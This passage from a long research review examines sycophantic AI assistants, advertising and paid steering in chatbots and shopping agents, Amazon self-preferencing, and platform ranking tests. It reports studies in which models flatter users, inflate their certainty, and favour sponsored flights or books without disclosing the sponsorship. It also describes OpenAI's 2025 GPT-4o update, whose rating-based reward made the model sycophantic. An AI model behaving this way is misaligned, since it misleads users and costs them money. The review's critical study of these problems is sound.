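By the end of the experiment, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also more inclined than people with the neutral assistant to act on the advice they received, though it was more self-centred.

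The drop in social satisfaction is about 0.20 SD. Ibrahim and colleagues think people were comparing their friends with the assistant. People felt better understood by other people than by the AI, but the gap shrank from 0.56 points with the neutral assistant to 0.13 with the sycophantic one. Those for whom it shrank most tended to be the least satisfied. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't randomise how understood people felt. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, so the finding needs replication.

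In the last study, 500 people tried three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three exchanges, which favours an assistant that is pleasant from the start.

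### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Users may reasonably want sympathy for a personal problem, but they might be expected to prefer accuracy on more ordinary tasks. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They gave the baseline no special instructions, and told one version to be mildly sycophantic and another to be strongly sycophantic. They told the fourth, the objective version, to be respectful, put accuracy first, point out faults in the user's reasoning and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.

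They first tested the models without human participants. The four versions answered 53% to 54% of general knowledge questions correctly. Their results differed more on another set of questions, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
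| Discussions that left the user less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Improvement in email quality, on a scale of 0 to 5 | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.24 |
| Words added to the email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

The second row comes from 200 people who discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. The last two rows come from 198 other people who drafted emails, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from the assistant.

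In the policy discussions, people were less satisfied with the objective assistant than with the baseline (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). They also rated it the least respectful version, despite its instructions. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the baseline on any of these measures. A company that relied on these ratings would have a reason not to make the model more objective, but none to make it more agreeable.

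People trusted the objective version less, even though it deserved more trust, at least for its resistance to pressure. This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because they had little chance to notice which version was more reliable. They discussed questions of opinion and never saw how the models did on the factual test. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the models' tone as well as how much they agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

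The emails improved about equally with every version of the assistant. People added more words after feedback from the objective assistant than from the mildly sycophantic one, but their emails were not measurably better. Sycophancy may therefore do the user very little harm in a short complaint to a shop. It would matter more if the user had a fact wrong and depended on the assistant to correct it.

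The objective assistant was also more likely than the baseline to make people less confident in their opinions. Whether this is a drawback depends on how good the argument was, since someone who has just heard a good objection to the four-day week should be less certain about it.

### Political opinions and self-image

Sycophantic assistants have the opposite effect on certainty. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. The first covered gun control, and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four groups in the first experiment. One talked to a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, one to a chatbot instructed to question it, and one to a chatbot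 without special instructions. The fourth, a control group, talked about owning cats and dogs.

Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and increased their certainty. According to the abstract, disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

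An example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) helps to explain why the extra certainty is a mistake. A chatbot will probably agree with someone who asks whether films are getting longer, and also with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Suppose a man is 60% sure that films are getting longer. If he treats the chatbot like a friend who gets such questions right 80% of the time, its agreement should make him 86% sure. But if it would have agreed whether or not he was right, its answer is not evidence, and he should still be 60% sure.

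In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts from those of its validation. Some versions of the chatbot supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's views, and the validation accounted for most of their enjoyment.

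Not every experiment finds these effects. In the discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, but with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant change after three weeks in how people rated themselves against the average person. They used a neutral assistant for comparison, and their participants talked about personal problems, so the results may not conflict.

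### Loneliness and attachment

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of longer use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

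When the researchers allowed for time spent, people who used a voice version ended up less emotionally dependent on the chatbot and slightly less lonely than those who typed. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

The people who spent the most time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people lonelier.

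People can grow more attached to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. When set to seek one strongly, it joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 had only one conversation.

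On scales of 0 to 100, people found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. They were also 6 points sadder when conversations ended. As the month went on, they found these versions less engaging and felt less understood by them, but became sadder at parting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and some sadness is normal when a month-long routine ends. Four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological or social health.

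Other trials have compared people who use a chatbot with people who don't, and their results differ.

- The 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to a daily companion chatbot or daily word games found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).
- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several institutions of an AI tool meant to support mental health. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster among people with the tool, whose resilience also improved.
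- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 SD.

In the deactivation trial, the two-week group also met more people face to face and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group (0.16 SD). Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection, so flattery about their private lives is unlikely to be the main explanation. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking the AI. Ruth might also talk to her colleagues more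 if she stopped asking an assistant for lesson plans.

As in the trials of leaving Facebook, people knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better. Dropout was also uneven, with 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group not completing the main trial's final survey. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly the less lonely ones, the two groups would differ even if AI had no effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they corrected for dropout, though such corrections can use only what the researchers measured. People who had used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, which gives some reason to doubt that heavy use caused the loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

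These trials compare different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. A tool that prompts students to look after their friendships could reduce loneliness even if a general assistant increases it by making other people's help unnecessary.

### Whether users notice, and whether warnings help

People can recognise flattery when it is strong enough. Yu and Rau showed 1,003 people five levels of reply to conflicts, from critical through neutral and supportive to effusive. Participants rated each level as more sycophantic than the last, with the sharpest rise between replies that offered limited support and those that took the user's side outright. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or moderately supportive replies and fell as the flattery increased.

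This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants trusted the approving assistant more. But that study compared only approval with disapproval, so it couldn't have detected a peak in between. Yu and Rau also asked people to rate each reply on statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective", which could have made them suspicious of replies they would otherwise have accepted.

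Ordinary agreement is harder to notice, perhaps because it looks like good judgement. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the approving assistant "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. People can notice agreement more easily when the assistant is also too friendly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which this combination reduced trust because people found it insincere.

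Telling people that advice comes from an AI doesn't protect them from being swayed by its approval. In their remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People who were told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its replies lower, but approving replies changed their view of the conflict just as much.

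That label didn't mention flattery, so a more specific warning might work better. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing warnings, prompts to reflect and openness about an assistant's style. Their results suggest that offering a choice of styles won't be enough, since most people who had tried all three chose the sycophantic one. A warning might not be enough either, because people enjoy feeling understood and may still enjoy it after they learn why the assistant agrees with them.

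### Being candid and still liked

Candour may not always lower approval, despite the objective assistant's low ratings. In Yu and Rau's study, people most trusted replies that acknowledged the user's feelings without taking their side completely, or that stayed neutral. They trusted critical and effusive replies less. If an assistant is already more flattering than the most trusted replies, its makers could make it both more candid and more trusted.

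A warmer tone may also reduce the extra moral trust people place in approving replies. In the first of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave half of the replies a friendly, informal style and the other half a machine-like one. The style didn't affect how people judged the conflict. But the approving reply's advantage in moral trust was 0.61 points in the machine-like style, and warmth reduced it by 0.57 points, to almost nothing. This result was only just significant, and warmth made no clear difference to performance trust, rated quality or the intention to return.

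The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If people enjoy validation, and one-sided facts are what distort their views, an assistant could validate people without slanting the facts. It could tell Ruth that being called lazy by a stranger would upset anyone, and then that she has the salary figure wrong. Naveed and Fain's objective assistant shows that a general instruction to be respectful isn't enough to achieve this. They suggest varying accuracy, agreement and style separately within the same conversations, to find out which of them users react to.

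Users may also get used to a less ingratiating assistant. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About half of the change came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time. A company that compares two assistants only on first conversations would therefore overestimate how much its regular users will miss the friendlier one.

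## Studies of paid and self-serving recommendations

A shop or an AI assistant can identify a product that would suit someone and still put another first, because its owner sells that other product or earns a fee for showing it. Researchers have looked for this on Amazon for several years, and they began testing chatbots after adverts reached AI assistants.

### Amazon's search results

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside other companies' products, and it decides which ones shoppers see first. Ranking one's own products above comparable ones is called self-preferencing. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) measured it with a browser extension that recorded the search results that a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable characteristics. This boost was 30% to 60% as large as the one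 sponsored products got.

Waldfogel (2024) explains that this comparison may not prove bias, because Amazon's brands may differ from other products in ways researchers can't observe. Suppose shoppers return Amazon's batteries less often than a rival's with the same price and star rating. A ranking that served shoppers well would put Amazon's first, but a researcher without data on returns would mistake this for self-preferencing. A hidden difference could also make the measured bias too small. Studies that measure prominence across the whole site, instead of in single searches, haven't always found a bias.

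The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sued Amazon in September 2023. It claims that Amazon's search favours the company's own products over ones Amazon knows to be better. It also claims that Amazon charges brands high fees to show irrelevant adverts that make search worse for shoppers. According to Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, the FTC alleges that Amazon did this deliberately, reportedly with the approval of its chairman, Jeff Bezos. A shop could profit from irrelevant adverts even if nobody bought the advertised products, because sellers pushed down the page would have to buy adverts to get back to the top.

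Amazon denies the claims. Fortune (2024) reports that when a judge let the case go ahead in 2024, Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle pointed out that courts must assume the alleged facts are true at that stage, and added, "They are not." He also said the FTC's approach would make shopping harder and more expensive. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The trial is due in early 2027, according to OPB's *Did Amazon trick people into paying for Prime?* (2025).

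The FTC and 22 state attorneys general have since brought a separate case, which accuses Amazon of secretly inflating prices in its search advert auctions for more than seven years, according to Retail Dive. The Next Web distinguishes this case from the earlier one because it concerns who captured value in the advertising market, not how Amazon treats its own products in search. Amazon says shoppers are 58% more likely to see adverts for products they would consider clicking on or buying, because it takes relevance into account and doesn't simply accept the highest bid. Such adverts could still be less useful than the unpaid results they push down the page.

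### Adverts in assistants

Google extended adverts to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries of search results, in May 2025. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the companies' official positions as of May 2026. Microsoft also shows adverts in Copilot, separately from the unpaid answer, and Perplexity lets people buy products within the app. Anthropic states that Claude will carry no adverts or unsolicited product placements, and that advertisers won't influence its answers.

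ChatGPT shows adverts below its answers to adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to label adverts clearly and keep them visually separate, and states that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It chooses them by the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier adverts. During the test, it also promised to keep adverts away from health, mental health and politics. People on the free plan can turn adverts off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October, adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

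Outsiders have mostly measured how often adverts appear. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the search-marketing company SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts and found adverts on 25% to 30% of commercial queries in both ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), from KampaignLab's marketing blog, reports that 88% of advertisers weren't cited in the answer next to their advert. This fits OpenAI's promise, but it is weak evidence because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they hadn't advertised. A better test would track how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after that company starts advertising.

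OpenAI reported in March that adverts had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, but it published no figures. One would expect steady trust if the adverts were harmless, but also if they were harmful and people hadn't noticed.

The promise also covers only ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company started testing in September. Someone who clicks an advert can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Even if ChatGPT's answer is independent, the next one this user reads comes from a chatbot meant to sell something.

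### Choosing a book with a biased chatbot

A chatbot that tries to sell something can be very persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the experiment. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

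The detection score in the table is the share of products a person identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
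| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Instructing the chatbot to persuade people made a large difference, while putting sponsored books first made little, even in a chat. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Labels may help more than this result suggests, because the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points and the two versions ran in separate experiments about two weeks apart. But a "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't show readers that the chatbot has undersold the others. The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about unsponsored ones, and were far more likely to attach caveats to the unsponsored ones. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end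 in a sponsored choice, while lavish praise for the sponsored book made no clear difference.

Whether the readers lost anything is less clear. Those who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched, but no more confident that their book suited them. When the researchers offered readers a dollar instead of the book, 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. After the researchers explained which books they had promoted, that share fell by about 5 points in the three persuasive versions, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that they hadn't learned from the labels what they learned from the explanation.

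Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But the experiment made steering easy. Each time a chatbot searched the catalogue, it got the five closest matches, one of them sponsored, so even the sponsored book was a reasonable fit, and nobody had to pay for it. The offer of a dollar measured how much people wanted a book that a chatbot had just recommended, which may differ from how much they would enjoy reading it.

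In an earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a chatbot worked adverts into its answers. Of 60 people who were also shown a sponsorship notice, 29 missed it and only 4 clicked on it to learn more. People who spotted the adverts tried to argue with them. One asked the chatbot to "remove the portion about nike, please", and another felt misled by a statement that was technically true. A company's average trust score could hide these reactions, because people who don't notice the adverts have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

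### Models told to favour a sponsor

Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade people, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave models more freedom to side with the user. They tested 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking website, with instructions that encouraged but didn't require them to favour sponsoring airlines. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at about half the price.

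Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Users who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, and users who seemed poor got it 49% of the time. When a user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but on average the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the alternative.

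Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to put the customer first, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, sometimes over 90% of the time.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on two of the original models and ten others. The ten others recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. In another test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were told to promote payday lenders, and they mentioned one to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. A failed first attempt showed how easily such measurements can go wrong. The model grading the answers ran out of space before it could reply, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%.

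These models were following the website owner's instructions, as a human salesperson might, and people on a booking site may expect some salesmanship. The tests show that these models can't be relied on to protect users from such instructions, but not that any company gives them to its assistant. OpenAI states that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The major developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

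An advert in a model's input may be enough to change its answer, even without a request to favour anyone. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advert for a drug raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. To keep answers independent, a company therefore has to keep adverts out of the model's input as well as its output.

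### What a sponsored flight could cost

In the flight tests, the sponsored ticket cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other one $500 to $700, on comparable schedules. Suppose Ruth wants to fly to Mumbai and the two fares are $1,350 and $600. If she follows a sponsored recommendation, she pays $750 more and gets nothing extra. At a commission of 10%, one of the rates that Wu and colleagues tried, the website earns $135. Ruth's loss is more than five times the commission, and most of the extra $750 goes to the airline.

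If the assistant recommends the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and Ruth always takes its advice, she loses about $350 on average. Maier and colleagues found that a short request for a neutral comparison table cut that rate to 1.0%, which would lower her average loss to $7.50. A table helps most when it lists something on which the paid option is plainly worse, such as price. But Ruth would have to think of asking for one, and she might not if she didn't know that airlines were paying the website.

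### Agents that do the shopping

People who let an AI agent buy for them may never see the alternatives. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how the layout and labels of a shop's page affect which product an agent picks. The table converts some of the paper's estimates into multipliers on the odds that the agent picks a product. A multiplier of 2 doubles the odds, and one below 1 reduces them.

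| Feature of the product | August 2025 | September 2025 | September, told to ignore position and put price first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top row | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 6.7 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Label suggesting scarcity | 0.7 | 0.8 | No significant effect |
| Price 10% higher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The agent slightly avoided products with a "Sponsored" label and products that seemed to be running out. It strongly favored products with the "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's own endorsement. According to the August estimates, the agent would be equally likely to buy a product with the badge and an identical one without it even if the first cost about 2.4 times as much. When the agent was told to put price first, the badge offset a price difference of only about 4%.

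An agent like this resists open advertising but leaves its user exposed to self-preferencing, because a shop could give the badge to its own brand. Trusting the badge may be reasonable, since a shop knows things about returns and complaints that an agent can't see, but paying more than double for it is probably a mistake. Instructions help, but a user has to know which ones to give. Telling the agent to ignore position, without mentioning price, lowered the top-row multiplier only from 1.9 to 1.5.

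An agent could also steer its user through the questions it asks before it looks at any products. If an agent asked Ruth how much legroom she wanted but never asked about her budget, an expensive airline would look like the natural choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this kind of steering only on synthetic shoppers, so we don't know how much real people would lose.

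### What adverts pay for

OpenAI's main defence of adverts is that they pay for free access. By the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. The adverts were therefore earning less than a dollar per user per year. If they appear below the answers and don't change them, many people would consider free access in return for seeing them a good bargain. The same defence doesn't work for steering, because a user like Ruth can lose several dollars for every dollar the company earns.

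*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a company that sells subscriptions and also shows adverts. A more capable assistant makes its adverts more valuable, which gives the company a reason to improve the service. A stricter limit on advertising therefore doesn't necessarily help users, since it may reduce the money for quality. But adverts also make the service less useful. When the company offers some plans with adverts and some without, its middle plans are worse in the model than they would be if it relied on subscriptions alone.

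Competition may also restrain companies. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) argues that too many adverts, or irrelevant ones, would make users less satisfied and less likely to return. This pressure protects people from adverts they find annoying, but much less from steering they don't notice, as with the paid adviser in the formal models. Most of the readers steered by a chatbot reported no bias, and they were more satisfied than those who had used the search page.

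The incentive to steer users further will probably grow. OpenAI aims to earn $100 billion a year from adverts by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). That would be about $83 a year for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported in October. Users can punish a company for steering them too far only if they have an alternative. The FTC and Amazon also disagree about whether Amazon's customers have one. The FTC accuses Amazon of being a monopoly, and Amazon replies that the FTC has left out many of the places where people shop.

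## Company tests, internal documents and court findings

Most academic trials are too small to rule out slight effects on wellbeing. Companies can test a change on millions of users without recruiting anyone, but outsiders learn the results only when a company publishes them, an employee leaks them or a lawsuit makes them public.

### Short tests and long ones

To test a change, a platform randomly splits some of its users into two groups, gives one the new version and compares how the groups behave. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gathers what staff from seven large platforms knew about such tests. A test before launch usually runs for one or two weeks and measures things like clicks and impressions (the number of times posts appear on people's screens). After launch, a company may keep a "holdback" group on the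 old version for another six to twelve months, which lets it measure retention, meaning whether people keep opening the app.

The two kinds of test can give different results. Suppose a new ranking makes people spend 3% more time in an app but drives away an extra 0.5% of the remaining users each month. After two weeks, total time is up by about 2.7% and the change looks like a success. After six months the gain is gone, and after a year total time is down by 3%.

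Companies can't simply replace short tests with long ones, because they don't want to wait a year for every decision and effects on retention are often small. If 60% of users open an app on a given day, a company needs nearly two million people in each of two groups to measure the difference between their shares to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Some effects also build up slowly. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed. After ten days they were spending 3% less time on the site, and their time there was still falling when the test ended. The 20% drop on Facebook in the 2020 election trial was an average over three months.

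Even a year-long test shows only whether people come back, which they may do out of habit or because their friends are there.

### Ranking by quality scores and survey answers

Most platforms already give some weight to signals other than engagement. One kind is a quality score, which is the same for every viewer and may come from paid raters, a model or a simple rule. The staff whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted generally believed that many quality scores increase retention in the long run, even if they reduce engagement at first. Three public cases fit this pattern.

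| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked videos by clicks and watch time, not clicks alone (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube moved down "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdback group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality scores for a random group of users | Impressions 0.4% higher after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

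In the Facebook test, the scores against clickbait and "ad farms" mattered most. Three cases can't show how often quality scores benefit a company. A company has little reason to publicise a quality score that permanently lost it users, and Cunningham and colleagues say they think platforms should use such signals more.

Five of the seven platforms also asked users about single posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Feeds built from such predictions would probably produce weaker results than Milli and colleagues got from real answers.

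The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Staff found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question because of the answers it gets. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

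In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but that others didn't, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys brings people back. A company that starts ranking by surveys may therefore have to accept losing some engagement without knowing whether it will return.

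None of these signals has much effect on broader measures. Ranking changes typically move wellbeing or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". It had reduced unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it quite difficult to raise general wellbeing.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

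Facebook made a much larger change in 2018, when it began to favour posts likely to lead to "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends. It then compared users who had the new ranking with a holdback group that did not.

The number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%. Another large comparison found barely significant or non-significant effects on satisfaction with the feed, the feed's relevance and whether it showed people who mattered to the user. After six months, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing.

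That last result is unusually precise. Even if only a tenth of those people were in the holdback group, the margin of error would have been about 0.02 SD, so the change can't have done much for the average user's wellbeing. But both groups' feeds ranked posts by predicted behaviour, so the test can't show what ranking itself does to people.

Critics were more worried about which posts the new ranking favoured, since angry comments counted too. Leaked Facebook analyses showed that civic and health posts with high engagement tended to be low quality. In 2021, the company stopped ranking civic posts higher for being likely to draw comments or shares, two of the signals that were supposed to indicate meaningful interaction.

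Many publishers say they respond to changes in ranking. If they started writing posts to provoke comments, both groups would have seen those posts, so the holdback test would have missed the effect.

### Hiding like counts on Instagram

In 2019, Instagram began testing a feed without public like counts, which it called Project Daisy internally. People could still see the number of likes on their own posts, but not on other people's. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the aim was to "depressurize" the app, especially for young people.

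Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents in 2021. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a working paper from Harvard's Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative, uses them to reconstruct the tests. The first three rows of the table come from that paper, and the last two from an internal study that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Measure on Instagram | Effect of hiding like counts |
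|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (margin of error ±0.9) |
| Clicks on adverts | −0.9% (±0.3) |
| Adverts shown in the feed | No significant change |
| Reports of negative comparison with other people | −2% |
| General wellbeing | No effect |

Users cared less about likes during the test. One was pleased that nobody else would notice when a post did poorly. Others missed the like counts, which had helped them find posts worth looking at.

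The company's researchers tentatively recommended launching the change on Instagram in March 2020. They called this "a judgment call" and cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics in its favour. They advised against launching it on Facebook, where older users had never worried much about likes. Teenagers on Facebook had reacted much as those on Instagram had, but made up only about 5% of its users.

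The Instagram launch didn't go ahead that March either. A later document discussed blocking it for missing commercial targets, including revenue. In May 2021, Instagram released hidden counts as a setting that users had to turn on.

Mosseri told reporters that hiding likes had affected people's feelings and their use of the app less than the company had expected. Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* reports that he also said some people really liked the change and others really didn't. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2023) rejected this explanation in a lawsuit against Meta (formerly Facebook). The complaint quotes staff who found a statistically significant drop in social comparison that grew over time, and who called hiding likes "one of the clearest things" the company could do for wellbeing. It alleges that Meta held back because of concerns about time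 spent, retention and "non-trivial revenue impacts".

Both sides could be describing the same results. With enough users, a 2% drop in negative comparisons is statistically significant but small enough to leave general wellbeing unchanged. Screenagers quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article about a slide that staff showed to Mark Zuckerberg in 2020. The slide reported no movement in "overall well-being measures". The complaint's quotations don't give the size of the benefit. They are better evidence that revenue was a reason against the change, and the documents leaked by Haugen support this.

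The complaint also cites an internal finding that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. The attorney general uses these figures to argue that an optional setting was nearly useless, which seems right. But they also imply that about 65% of people turned the counts back on, which inertia can't explain. Most users apparently wanted to see the counts, though people can want to see counts that make them feel worse.

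### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. The new version did well in the company's standard evaluations, and users in a small split test liked it, but some experts who tried it by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and within three days the company began to withdraw it.

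OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. None of the company's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, so good scores couldn't rule it out. OpenAI wrote that its A/B test "didn't have the right signals" either.

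*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article reprinted by *Khaleej Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that people in the split test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. If so, return visits were as misleading as the ratings, at least during that test.

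They also report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. By the employees' account, OpenAI released the model despite a warning about this specific fault. The company maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and says it let good numbers outweigh a vague unease.

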